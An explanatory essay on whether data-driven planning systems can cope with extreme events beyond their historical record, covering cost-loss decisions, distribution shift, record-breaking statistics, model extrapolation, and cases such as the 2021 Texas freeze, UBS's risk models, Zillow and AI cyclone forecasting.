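# Can data-driven planning systems handle extreme events outside their historical record?

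## Planning from a historical record, and events that fall outside it

A data-driven planning system chooses actions using a model fitted to past data, with or without a human approving the choice. Grid operators use such systems to decide how much generating capacity to hold ready, insurers to price cover, weather services to decide when to warn the public, and farmers to decide what to plant and when. These uses all depend on the past being a fair guide to the day or season ahead. Occasionally it isn't, because a heatwave, flood or drought is more extreme than anything in the data. Researchers disagree about whether these systems can still choose well in such cases, partly because people mean several different things by an event "outside the record".

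### From data to action

A data-driven planning system uses a model fitted to past observations. The model produces a forecast, often as a probability. An objective assigns a value to each possible outcome, and the system picks the action that scores best on that objective.

A recent rain-forecasting model has all of these parts. *MW-Nowcast* (2026) describes forecasts of extreme rain up to six hours ahead. The model produces an ensemble, meaning a set of forecasts for the same time whose spread expresses the uncertainty, and the share of members above a chosen rain rate becomes the probability of rain that heavy. If 3 members out of 50 exceed the rate, the probability is 6%. A user acts when the probability reaches some threshold. Acting costs C each time, and failing to act when the rain does come costs L, so the average expense is

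(hits × C + false alarms × C + misses × L) / number of occasions.

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* sets out the cost-loss rule, which dates from the early twentieth century. Protecting against an event costs C whether or not the event happens. Not protecting costs L if it happens and nothing if it doesn't, so the average cost is pL, where p is the probability of the event. Protection is therefore cheaper on average whenever p is greater than C/L, so the best threshold for protecting depends only on C and L.

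Suppose a grower can spend 10 on frost protection for a crop that would otherwise lose 200 in a frost. Protection is worth buying when the chance of frost is above 10/200, or 5%. If the model puts the chance at 1% when it is really 8%, the grower does not protect and expects to lose 0.08 × 200 = 16, when spending 10 would have removed the risk. If the true chance were 4%, the same forecast would do no harm, because a forecast error adds to expected losses only when the forecast and the true chance are on opposite sides of the threshold. Needless protection wastes at most 10, while an unprotected frost costs 190 more than protecting would have.

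Thresholds tend to be low in practice. Richardson collects values of C/L from earlier studies: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel on aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. *GenCast* (2023), which presents an AI ensemble model from Google DeepMind, applies the same rule and notes that preparing for an extreme event is often worthwhile even at a small probability. Many decisions therefore depend on whether a probability is 2% or 6%, and a record of a few decades is least useful for telling such small probabilities apart. A 50-member ensemble is also coarse in this range, because it can only give probabilities in steps of two percentage points. In Richardson's idealised calculations, users with low thresholds benefit from several hundred members when the event is rare.

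The rule also needs calibrated forecasts, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Forecasters can often correct poor calibration by relabelling the probabilities. If frost followed 20% of the past forecasts that gave it a 10% chance, a user can read the next 10% as 20%. But relabelling requires past cases, and there are none for an event that has never happened. A planner with no forecast is even worse off, because the fallback is the event's historical frequency. If that frequency is zero, a planner who follows the rule will never protect against the event, however cheap protection is.

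Richardson acknowledges that the model assumes money can express every consequence and that the user cares only about the long-run average. A farm that one bad season would bankrupt does not fit the second assumption very well.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model learned from and the conditions people use it in. Here, x stands for the inputs (temperature, rain, soil) and y for the outcome (the harvest). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) sorts shifts into three kinds according to what changes and what stays the same.

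Covariate shift is a change in how often different inputs occur, while the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. A farming example is a yield model fitted to mild summers and then used in a run of hot ones, when plants still respond to any given temperature as before. Chakravarty (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Climate-Aware Crop Yield Prediction with Earth Observation Data*, argues that most yield models have never been properly tested under such shifts, and tests two on regions and years that differ from their training data.

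Prior-probability shift, or label shift, is a change in how often each outcome occurs, while the inputs that accompany a given outcome stay the same. *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?* (2026) fits models to data from several countries in sub-Saharan Africa and predicts yields in a country left out. Mean yields range from 1,256 kg per hectare in Nigeria to 3,993 in Rwanda. Rwanda was the hardest country to predict, with a typical error above 2,100 kg per hectare in every model variant. Kenya and Tanzania, whose yields are distributed almost identically, were the easiest. The paper describes label shift as the main obstacle. That may be right, but its measure of shift compares only the yields, so it shows that their frequencies differ between countries but not that the inputs accompanying a given yield stay the same. For Nigeria, the paper also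 suggests crude location data as a cause of the errors.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, as when the same weather produces a different harvest than it used to. *Greater sensitivity to drought accompanies maize yield increase in the US Midwest* gives an example. It uses field-level data from 1995 to 2012 and finds that yields rose at every level of drought stress but also became more sensitive to dry air. Farmers had been sowing more densely, and better varieties did not offset the effect. A model fitted to the 1995 crop would understate a drought's effect on the 2012 crop.

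*Changes in the drought sensitivity of US maize yields*, a later study of the same question, tried two methods. The one that relied on weather differences from year to year was inconclusive because droughts are too rare. NASA Harvest's summary of the study, *Quantifying Drought Sensitivity Changes in U.S. Maize Yields*, reports a 55% rise in the average sensitivity of yields to how much water the soil can store. So the relation that matters most in an extreme year had changed, but there were too few extreme years to detect the change from yearly weather differences.

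These kinds of shift rarely occur alone. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes the criticism that pure covariate shift and pure label shift are too narrow for common uses, and works with a form that combines them. An extreme season can also fall outside the old data entirely. Under ordinary covariate shift, the old data contain a few hot summers even if the new data contain more, but a summer hotter than any in the old data has no such overlap. Predicting its harvest requires extrapolation, and the data can't be used to check whether the old relation between temperature and harvest still holds at higher temperatures.

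### Gray swans and black swans

People say "unprecedented" of at least four different situations, and a planner's prospects differ a great deal among them.

The mildest case is a rare event that is already in the record. Hurricane Sandy set a record storm tide (surge plus tide) in New York City in 2012, but its surge at the Battery, on the tip of Manhattan, was 2.8 metres, compared with 4.0 metres for a hurricane in 1821. *Grey swan tropical cyclones* (Lin and Emanuel, 2015) does not count Sandy as a grey swan for this reason, and it excludes Hurricane Katrina because several studies had anticipated what such a storm would do to New Orleans. Whether an event is in the record depends partly on how far back someone looked. Sandy would still have been new to a planner whose data began in 1950.

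Some events break the record in one place but are familiar in others. *Record-breaking extremes in a warming climate* (Fischer, Bador and colleagues, 2025) lists the summer of 2022 in the UK, when the temperature passed 40 °C for the first time. Such temperatures are unremarkable in Seville. British data from before then contain no example of such a day, but a model could learn from the thousands in worldwide data, provided that it can apply what it learns from Spain to England.

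An event absent from all the data is harder to handle than one absent only from the local record. Nobody has observed a tropical cyclone in the Persian Gulf, but the water is hot enough to sustain one. Lin and Emanuel simulated cyclones there with a model that generates storms from physics and the large-scale state of the atmosphere instead of from past storm tracks. The worst of their 3,100 simulated storms for Dubai would be new to the whole world, not just the Gulf. Its winds reached 115 metres per second, compared with 87 for Typhoon Haiyan, the strongest observed cyclone they cite.

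Lin and Emanuel use "grey swan" for a storm that people would not predict from history alone but might predict by combining historical data with physical knowledge. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, apply the term to learned models, for which a gray swan is a physically possible event missing from the training data. Researchers can therefore create gray swans by removing storms from the data. Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones, and the model they trained on the remaining data could not forecast the strongest ones.

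Finally, there are events that nobody has conceived of. In *Prologue to The Black Swan*, Taleb (2007) gives a Black Swan three attributes: nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility, its impact is extreme, and people afterwards concoct explanations that make it look predictable. Planners can't apply the cost-loss rule to such an event, because the rule requires a probability and a loss for an event they have already identified. Lin and Emanuel likewise say that people can prepare for grey swans, but can only react to black swans and recover from them.

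Taleb and climate scientists use the term "gray swan" differently. Taleb's *Glossary* has an entry for the "Mandelbrotian Gray Swan", which covers earthquakes, blockbuster books and stock market crashes. People can partly allow for these events but cannot calculate them precisely. To a climate scientist, a gray swan must be physically possible and missing from the historical record. Many of Taleb's gray swans would not meet that definition, because events such as earthquakes appear throughout the record.

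### How often records fall

An event beyond the local record sounds like a freak. Mostly it isn't.

Suppose a farm has 40 years of data on its hottest day of the year, the climate is stable, and the years are independent. Each of those 40 values and the next 20 is equally likely to be the largest of the 60, so the chance that the next 20 years contain a new maximum is 20/60, or one in three. Going year by year gives the same answer. The chance that year t sets a record is 1/t, and *Spatio-temporal modeling for record-breaking temperature events in Spain* (2024) adds that records in different years are independent under these conditions. The chance of no record in years 41 to 60 is therefore 40/41 × 41/42 × … × 59/60, which cancels to 40/60. *Record occurrence and record values in daily and monthly temperatures* (2012) points out that the shape of the distribution doesn't affect the result.

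Few plans depend on a single quantity. For ten independent quantities, the chance that at least one sets a new maximum in 20 years is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 98%. If record lows count as well as highs, even a single quantity has a 56% chance of leaving its historical range. Real quantities move together, which lowers the 98% but also makes simultaneous records more likely. Fischer and colleagues cite Germany's 2018 growing season, which was a record for both heat and dryness.

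Fischer and colleagues use the term "record-shattering" for events that break the previous record by a large margin, typically more than one standard deviation of the annual maxima. For quantities with heavy tails, such as daily rainfall, the margins tend to grow as the record lengthens, even in a stable climate. Margins matter because people tend to adapt only to the worst they have experienced in a lifetime, as Fischer, Sippel and Knutti (2021) describe in *Increasing probability of record-shattering climate extremes*.

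A trend raises the odds. If the average climbs by ν a year, and the yearly values scatter around it in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, Fischer and colleagues give the chance of a record in year n as approximately

1/n + (ν/σ) × (2√π / e²) × √ln(n²/8π)

for a long record and a slow trend. The 1/n term dwindles as the years pass. The other term hardly changes, so under a steady trend the records never dry up. With ν at 3% of σ, the chance in year 41 goes from 2.4% to about 5.4%.

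Observations support this. *Record-breaking temperatures reveal a warming climate* (2010) looked at European stations from 1976 to 2005. With thirty years of data for each of 365 calendar days, chance alone should produce about 12 daily heat records per station in the last year. The stations averaged 17, and the paper attributes the extra five to warming. The gap has since widened. Fischer and colleagues find that in 2016–2024, all-time daily heat records on land were more than four times as frequent as they would be in a stable climate. One-day rainfall records were more than 40% more frequent, and cold records were at most half as frequent. One in three is therefore too low for heat and too high for cold. It is also an average over places. In *Likelihood of record breaking heat controlled by current record margin*, Li, Maycock and colleagues (2026) link the odds at a given place partly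 to the margin of its current record. This makes sense, since a town that has just had an exceptionally hot summer would need even more extreme heat to set a new record.

### Five views

A planner who relies on a few decades of data should expect some events to fall outside the range of that data. Researchers take five main positions on how to handle such events.

- Sceptics hold that a historical record cannot support plans for events beyond it, because nothing in the data settles what happens there.
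- Others think that models trained on enough varied data can carry knowledge of an extreme from places that have had it to places that haven't.
- Statisticians of extremes and climate modellers argue that planners can put bounds on unseen events, either by extending the tail of a fitted distribution to long return periods (the average gap between exceedances of a level) or by simulating storms that never happened.
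- Advocates of robust planning would stop looking for the plan that suits the best forecast and choose one that does tolerably well across a wide range of outcomes.
- A fifth camp relies on watching conditions as they develop and revising the plan while there is still time to change it.

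## The view that a historical record cannot support plans beyond it

The cost-loss rule needs a probability, and sceptics doubt that a historical record can supply one for an event it doesn't contain, such as an unprecedented drought. They see such an event as a case of what the economist Frank Knight called "uncertainty". In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" for cases where people can measure the probabilities and "uncertainty" for cases where they can't. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst, but he knows roughly what share will, so he can treat the breakage as an ordinary cost. Knight thought that most business decisions were so nearly unique that nobody could collect enough similar cases to work out a frequency, and the person deciding had to rely on judgment.

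This view is slightly too strong, because a record without an event does limit how probable the event can be. If the event had a yearly chance of 7.2%, the chance of 40 independent years without it would be about 5%. By the usual statistical standard, 40 empty years are therefore compatible with any yearly chance from zero to about 7%. But most of the thresholds Richardson collected lie inside that range, so a user often can't tell from the record whether to protect against the event.

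Taleb's objection is about the size of losses as well as their frequency. The average loss depends on events that a short record will probably lack when a few enormous losses make up most of the total. Suppose a region's ordinary losses average 3 a year, and a disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 200 costs 1,000. The disaster adds 5 a year, so the true average is 8. About 82% of 40-year records contain no disaster, and planners using them would estimate an average near 3. Planners whose record contains one disaster would estimate about 28, so both groups would be far from the true average.

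Water engineers have had a similar debate since Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008), in *Stationarity is dead*, attacked the assumption behind most dams and flood defences. That assumption, stationarity, is that natural systems fluctuate within an unchanging envelope. Under it, the highest flood of the year has the same probability distribution every year, so an engineer can fit that distribution to past floods and build for the level with, say, a 1% yearly chance. If the climate shifts the distribution, the structure no longer gives the intended protection. The world spends more than half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure, and Milly and colleagues argue that planners should stop relying on stationarity for works that last for decades.

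Milly and colleagues take a milder position than their title suggests. They want planners to update their methods, and according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *21st century water management* (2008), they think models should synthesise observations but can never replace them. Their co-author Zbigniew Kundzewicz says there that the past has lost "much of its value" as a guide for water management. Their argument rests on the climate changing, whereas Knight's would apply even if it never changed.

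### What the data leave open

The first technical reason for doubt is what philosophers call under-determination, which means that many different rules fit the same data. Suppose a farm has four seasons on record, with average summer highs of 24, 26, 28 and 30 °C and crop yields of 7, 8, 9 and 10 tonnes per hectare, respectively. Rules that fit all four seasons can still predict different yields at 34 °C.

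A straight line, 0.5 × T − 5, where T is the temperature, passes through all four points and gives 12 tonnes. Now subtract this from the line:

(T − 24)(T − 26)(T − 28)(T − 30) / 240

The extra term is zero at each of the four observed temperatures, so the new curve fits the record exactly as well as the line does. At 34 °C the term equals 10 × 8 × 6 × 4 / 240, or 8, and the predicted harvest drops to 4 tonnes. Changing the 240 can produce any other predicted harvest at 34 °C.

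| Model | 24 °C | 26 °C | 28 °C | 30 °C | 34 °C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Curve | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| Regression tree | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

If the grower needs 6 tonnes to cover costs, planting is the better choice if the line is right, and leaving the field empty is better if the curve is right. More data of the same kind would hardly help, because the line and the curve are never more than 0.07 tonnes apart between 24 and 30 °C, and ordinary variation between seasons would hide that difference. For the same reason, the two models would get almost identical scores on test seasons held back from that range. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) discuss a version of this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

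The last row of the table shows a regression tree, a common type of model that divides the inputs into ranges and predicts the average past outcome in each. Its last split falls between 28 and 30 °C, say at 29, so it predicts 10 tonnes for every summer hotter than that, whether the temperature reaches 31 °C or 45 °C. A random forest averages many such trees, so it can never predict an outcome above the highest or below the lowest in its training data. It therefore cannot predict a record electricity demand or a record crop failure, whatever the weather. Modellers can avoid this limit, for example by having the trees predict departures from a fitted line, but any extrapolation then comes from the line.

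A neural network behaves differently. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which return zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged, so the network's output is made of straight pieces joined together. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that a two-layer network's predictions approach a straight line in any direction away from the origin, and that the error in the slope shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance from the origin. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained in infinitesimally small steps, but experiments with real networks of various depths and widths gave the same result. Their predictions became nearly linear almost immediately outside the training data, where fitted straight lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation.

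In the crop example, a ReLU network would therefore probably carry on somewhere near the 12-tonne line. That forecast is reasonable if the crop keeps responding in the same way, but far too high if the crop starts to die at 32 °C. Xu and colleagues' networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They did well on linear functions, but only when the training data extended in every direction. Errors were much larger when some inputs were always positive in training or one never varied. The paper links this to missing combinations in the data, as when every camel in a set of photographs stands in a desert. Similarly, a farm record in which every hot summer was also dry contains no evidence about heat with plenty of rain.

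Xu and colleagues also found conditions in which extrapolation works, which weakens the sceptics' case. A network whose units compute the right kind of curve can extrapolate that curve. Graph networks, which pass information between linked points, found shortest paths through networks larger than any they had trained on, once the designers had built the right non-linear step into them. The correct form came from someone who understood the task, or from a long search among designs. So under-determination rules out plans based on data alone, but not plans that also use a well-founded assumption about how the world behaves outside the data.

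The strict version of the argument would also rule out predictions within the range of the record. Infinitely many curves pass through the four points and differ widely at 27 °C, yet people still predict harvests there. They assume that harvests change smoothly with temperature, and they have checked this often enough to trust it. The assumption is harder to check at 34 °C, but that is a difference of degree.

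### The optimizer's curse

A planner who picks the option with the best predicted value will on average be disappointed, even if no single estimate is biased. Smith and Winkler (2006) explain in *The Optimizer's Curse* that all such estimates contain errors, and the option with the highest estimate is likely to be one whose error happened to be favourable. The entry *Optimizer's curse*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes their example of three options that are all truly worth 0, with estimates that scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

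The curse is weaker when one option is clearly better than the others. This pattern remained after Smith and Winkler corrected some of the paper's simulation results in 2007.

Overestimation is worse for plans that rely on extrapolation, because their estimates have the largest errors. Suppose ten familiar plans and one unfamiliar plan are all worth 0, but the standard error of the estimate is 1 for each familiar plan and 3 for the unfamiliar one. If all eleven had the same standard error, the unfamiliar plan would rank first 1 time in 11, or 9%. With the larger error it ranks first about 31% of the time, and when it does, its estimated value averages about 3.4. An optimiser therefore tends to favour the options with the least data. Planners that learn from logs of past decisions likewise tend to favour actions that rarely appear in the logs.

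Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that pulls each estimate towards a prior expectation, and pulls noisier estimates harder. This would remove most of the unfamiliar plan's advantage in the example above, but it requires knowing how noisy each estimate is. Planners can measure their past errors inside the record but have to guess outside it, and a planner who believed that the unfamiliar plan's error was also 1 would correct its estimate far too little.

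### Texas, February 2021

Sceptics can point to three cases in which plans failed in these ways. The deadliest was the Texas power shortage of February 2021, when a long freeze raised demand for heating while shutting down power plants.

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, expected winter demand to peak at 57,699 megawatts (MW). The *Winter Reliability Assessment* (2020) by NERC, which oversees the reliability of North American grids, put ERCOT's reserve margin at 49.8%, against a reference level of 13.75%. It reported that ERCOT anticipated no reliability issues, but added that emergency measures might be necessary if extreme demand coincided with extreme outages.

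ERCOT had also looked at harsher cases. Its extreme demand forecast, based on the 2011 winter peak, was 67,208 MW. It assumed ordinary plant outages of 8,616 MW, the average of the previous three winters, and extreme outages of 13,953 MW, which it considered the 95th percentile. It would still have had 1,352 MW to spare if extreme demand and extreme outages coincided. The official inquiry, FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), notes that ERCOT never added weak wind to that combination. Doing so would have shown a shortfall of 3,927 MW.

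The freeze was far worse than any of these cases. Demand would have reached an estimated 76,819 MW if ERCOT had not cut customers off, and an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable for more than two days. The plan's worst case underestimated demand by about 9,600 MW and outages by about 20,000 MW. ERCOT disconnected up to 20,000 MW of demand to keep the grid from collapsing. FERC and NERC report that more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power and at least 210 people died. They cite an estimate by analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas that the outages cost the state's economy $80 billion to $130 billion.

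Texas had experienced comparable cold before February 2021. In *How unprecedented was the February 2021 Texas cold snap?*, Doss-Gollin, Farnham and colleagues (2021) estimated how much heating each past freeze would require if it hit Texas today, by measuring how far temperatures fell below 65 °F and weighting each place by its 2020 population. Over the worst six hours, December 1989 was substantially more severe than February 2021. Over two days the two were about equal, and 1951 and 1983 came close. FERC and NERC likewise call severe cold and freezing rain "far from unprecedented" in the region.

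*Winterization of Texan power system infrastructure is profitable but risky* (2021) finds that the 2021 frost in Texas was the longest in seven decades, with a return period of 141 years. The paper also estimates that the current power system would have had eight other severe shortages in the weather of 1950 to 2021. The largest would have come in the weather of 1989, but none would have lasted as long or cut off as much demand as the one in 2021. So a planner who had used seventy years of weather would still have underestimated the disaster, but would have known that the system was in serious danger.

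The sceptics' view gets some support from 1989, when the Texas grid had less than three hours of rolling blackouts in cold at least as intense as that of February 2021. Electricity now heats around 55% of the state's homes and commercial buildings, according to Doss-Gollin and colleagues, so cold weather strains the grid differently. The 1989 temperatures were still informative, but planners needed to combine them with a model of the present-day grid because the demand figures from that year would have misled them.

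Some of the failure had nothing to do with extrapolation. Across the area the freeze hit, 81% of generator outages from freezing happened at temperatures above the plants' own stated design limits. After a similar event in 2011, FERC and NERC had recommended better protection against cold, but Rich Glick, then FERC's chairman, said that "those recommendations were not acted on" (Daily Energy Insider, *FERC, NERC call for greater industry preparedness to prevent winter outages*, 2021). Jeff Dennis of Advanced Energy Economy, an industry group, told Utility Dive (2021) that people could no longer think of such freezes as black swans.

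The most extreme demand forecast in ERCOT's next winter assessment, in November 2021, was 72,772 MW, which S&P Global (2021) pointed out was below the demand of the previous February. According to FOX 4's *Texas grid vulnerable to blackouts during severe winter weather, despite new preparations* (2021), the forecast still used the weather of 2011. ERCOT's worst case left out the February 2021 event even though it was already on record.

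### Bank risk models, 2007–08

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the trading loss that a bank estimates it will exceed on only a small share of days, often 1%. Banks commonly calculate it from the price movements of recent years, assuming that the next day's movements will resemble them.

The Swiss bank UBS lost about $18.7 billion on US mortgage investments in 2007 and explained why in its *Shareholder Report on UBS's Write-Downs* (2008). Much of the loss came from "super senior" securities, which are the last to take losses when borrowers in a pool of loans default. Because these securities had the top credit rating, AAA, the bank's value-at-risk (VaR) model used the price history of AAA products from the previous five years, when prices had barely moved. As a result, even unhedged positions added little to the bank's measured risk.

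Other banks' models performed badly too. In August 2007 David Viniar, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, told the *Financial Times* that the bank was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If daily returns followed a bell curve, a loss of even eight standard deviations would occur about once in six trillion years of trading, so the bell curve was clearly the wrong distribution.

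House prices had fallen across the United States in the 1930s and in several regions in the 1980s and 1990s, but the five years before 2007 contained only a national boom. With a longer record, UBS would have seen that house prices could fall. But no price history could have shown how its securities would behave in a housing slump, because the securities were new. Predicting that required working out what happens to a pool of mortgages when borrowers across the country default together.

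In 2009 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, responded by requiring banks to calculate a second VaR figure using data from a year of severe market stress, such as 2007–08. This compensates for a calm recent past, but only for kinds of crisis that have already happened.

### Zillow's home-buying programme, 2021

Zillow, an American property company, bought houses directly from their owners to resell within months, which meant forecasting their prices that far ahead. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). It then wrote down its housing inventory by about $304 million, because it had paid more than it now expected to get back, and forecast a further $240 million to $265 million of losses for the fourth quarter (Zillow Group, 2021). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) put the operation's total third-quarter loss at more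 than $380 million. Zillow closed the programme and cut a quarter of its staff.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said that home prices had been far more unpredictable than the company anticipated. He has a point, since US house prices were then rising faster than at any earlier time in the Case-Shiller national index, which begins in 1987. But they kept rising through the autumn, and Zillow lost money because it had expected to sell homes for more than the market would pay. It was also slow to resell them, which it blamed on limited capacity. Sales slipped into the next quarter, so its forecasts had to hold for longer.

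Zillow had another problem, which could have occurred in an ordinary market. An owner is more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low. Even if the company's valuations were right on average across all houses, they would still have been too high on average across the houses it bought. This resembles the optimizer's curse, with sellers choosing the overestimates. The published figures don't separate this effect from that of the unusual 2021 market, so Zillow is weaker evidence about unprecedented conditions than it first appears.

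### The dispute over stationarity

Planners could respond to the Texas and UBS cases by using longer records, but sceptics object that the added data would be older and come from different conditions. The Texas grid had a different heating load in 1989, and the mortgages of the 1930s were not packaged into super senior securities. Planners have to choose between a short record that resembles the present and a long one that contains the extremes, and they can't settle that choice from the data.

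Some hydrologists still defend stationary models. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, object that stationarity is a property of a mathematical model, so a river's behaviour can't refute it. They also argue that if wet years tend to cluster over long spans, a stationary model can produce decades of drought or flood without any change in its underlying distribution. In their view, the usual mistake is to treat the years as independent.

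Long-range clustering greatly reduces what a planner can learn from a record. If the years are independent and have standard deviation σ, the average of 100 of them has a standard error of σ/10. With clustering, the error is σ/100^(1 − H), where H measures the strength of the clustering and equals 0.5 for independent years. At H = 0.8 the error is about σ/2.5, so 100 years of data give about as precise an average as six independent years.

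Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, object to the usual replacement for a stationary model, which is a model whose distribution changes over time. Such a model has more quantities to estimate from the same few decades of data, so its estimates of rare floods can be even less certain. They would include a trend only when there is good evidence of a physical cause. Forty years of rising floods may be a trend that will continue or part of a slow swing that will reverse, and a planner who mistakes one for the other can build far too much or too little.

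None of this makes a historical record more informative than Milly and colleagues thought, and if years cluster, the record is less informative. The disagreement is over how to plan given that limit, and the right answer probably depends on the hazard. For heat, physics predicts a trend, and the surplus of heat records that Fischer and colleagues counted is consistent with it, so a stationary model is hard to defend. For floods on a single river, the evidence for a trend is often much weaker.

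### Human planners rely on the past too

The sceptics' argument applies to people as well as to fitted models. People at ERCOT chose the 2011 winter as their worst case. People at UBS accepted five calm years as a guide to mortgage securities. A planner's memory is a short record too. To recommend human judgment over a data-driven system, someone would therefore have to show that people do better beyond the record, and not only that the system does badly there.

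People do have some advantages. An engineer can reason that water will freeze in a plant's unprotected pipes without having seen it happen there. On 28 January 2021, more than two weeks before the blackouts, ERCOT's meteorologist began warning colleagues that severe cold might arrive in mid-February. But the meteorologist still compared the expected cold with that of 2011.

The advice that Texas ignored also relied on the historical record. After the 2011 freeze, the official inquiry recommended that companies consider designing new plants to run at the lowest temperature ever recorded in the nearest city. FERC and NERC list this among the measures that could have helped prevent the 2021 disaster.

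## The view that learned models can carry knowledge from one place to another

Optimists would fit a model to data from the whole globe so that it can learn from extremes in other places, whereas sceptics usually have a single place's record in mind. If the same process produces heavy rain in Florida and Arabia, a model could learn that process from Florida's storms and then forecast a similar storm in Arabia.

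### One model for the whole globe

An AI weather model takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment, predicts the state a few hours later (usually six), and uses that prediction as the input for the next step. It applies largely the same fitted parameters everywhere, so training on storms in one region affects how it forecasts storms in another. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

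Sharing parameters is most useful when a region's record lacks some combination of conditions. Heavy rain depends partly on how much moisture the wind carries in, which is roughly wind speed times humidity. Suppose a dry region has had winds of 20 metres per second with 6 grams of water vapour per kilogram of air, and winds of 10 metres per second with 12 grams, so the product was 120 both times. A day with 20 metres per second and 12 grams would give 240, double the record, though the region has had both that wind speed and that humidity before. A model fitted only to that region has no example of such a day, but one also fitted to a wetter region may have hundreds.

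Without examples from somewhere, neural networks can fail even in very simple systems. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, recall a test that Scher and Messori published in 2019. It used the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz devised in 1963 as a drastically simplified model of convection:

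dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

Here x, y and z describe the state of the system, and σ, ρ and β are constants. With Lorenz's choice of constants, the state never repeats but stays on a butterfly-shaped figure. A network trained on the whole figure reproduced it almost perfectly. When Scher and Messori left part of the figure out of the training data, the network did very poorly on that part.

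The same three equations hold over the whole figure, and reversing the signs of x and y leaves them unchanged, so one wing mirrors the other. Someone who noticed this symmetry could work out a missing wing from the other one. An ordinary network does not have the symmetry built in. Using the same parameters across the globe builds in a comparable assumption, that air in one place behaves like air in another.

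### Removing cyclones from the training data

Cyclones provide the most direct test of whether learned models can carry knowledge from one place to another. Sun and colleagues found that a model trained without strong cyclones could not forecast the strongest ones. They also tested whether training on storms in one ocean could make up for missing storms in another. They used FourCastNet, an AI weather model that takes much less compute to train than newer ones.

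The air pressure at a cyclone's centre falls as the storm intensifies. Sun and colleagues made four reduced versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. From one, they removed every sample with a sea-level pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics, which roughly removes storms of Category 3 to 5, the top three grades on the hurricane scale. This removed a quarter of the data, so they made a control version of the same size and seasonal mix that kept all the strong storms. The other two versions each left out strong storms in only one ocean basin.

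| Training data | What Sun and colleagues removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Control | A random quarter, keeping all strong cyclones | About as good as with full data |
| No strong cyclones | Tropical samples below 988 hPa | Storms stalled or weakened |
| No strong cyclones in the western Pacific | The same, for that basin only | Storms there intensified, but less accurately than with full data |
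| No strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | The same, for that basin only | Storms there intensified, but less accurately than with full data |

Sun and colleagues trained five networks on each dataset from different random starting values, 25 in all. They tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that they treated as Category 5 because the storms' pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different initial states, making 5,100 forecasts per dataset. They ran this full set twice, starting one day before each storm crossed the 988 hPa threshold and then one day after.

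The versions differed in their forecasts of Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 140 km/h in 24 hours in 2023. The full and control versions forecast this about a day late, but in almost all their forecasts the storm's pressure fell below 970 hPa. In every forecast from the version without strong cyclones, Lee weakened at first and then slowly recovered, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster using that version would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm.

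The other storms followed the same pattern. When forecasts started from the weak phase, the version trained without strong cyclones had some skill on the first day, but its storms almost stopped intensifying near 988 hPa and barely got below 980. When they started from the strong phase, where the initial state was already outside the training data, it forecast that the storms would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

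The same version forecast the storms' tracks about as well as the full version, because large-scale winds steer cyclones and those winds are not rare. It also did about as well on global weather and on Category 1 and 2 storms, so someone choosing a model by the usual accuracy scores would have had no reason to reject it.

When strong storms were removed from the training data for only one basin, FourCastNet still forecast intensification for every Category 5 storm tested in that basin, with many forecast pressures well below 970 hPa. The western Pacific is the harder case because its storms make up about half of the samples removed in the global version, which excludes strong storms from every basin, compared with about 9% for the North Atlantic. Even so, the version trained without strong western Pacific storms matched the version trained on the full data on 3 of the 13 storms there. Sun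 and colleagues suggest that it did worse on the other 10 because it had fewer intense storms to learn from.

Low pressure alone was not enough for this transfer. The training data without strong tropical cyclones still included many mid-latitude storms with pressures below 988 hPa, but they did not help. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from the heat released when water vapour condenses, and its strongest winds are close to the centre. Mid-latitude storms grow from temperature contrasts between air masses, and their low pressure often comes with light winds. The Atlantic and the western Pacific have the same kind of cyclone, so a relation between wind and pressure that holds in one basin also holds in the other.

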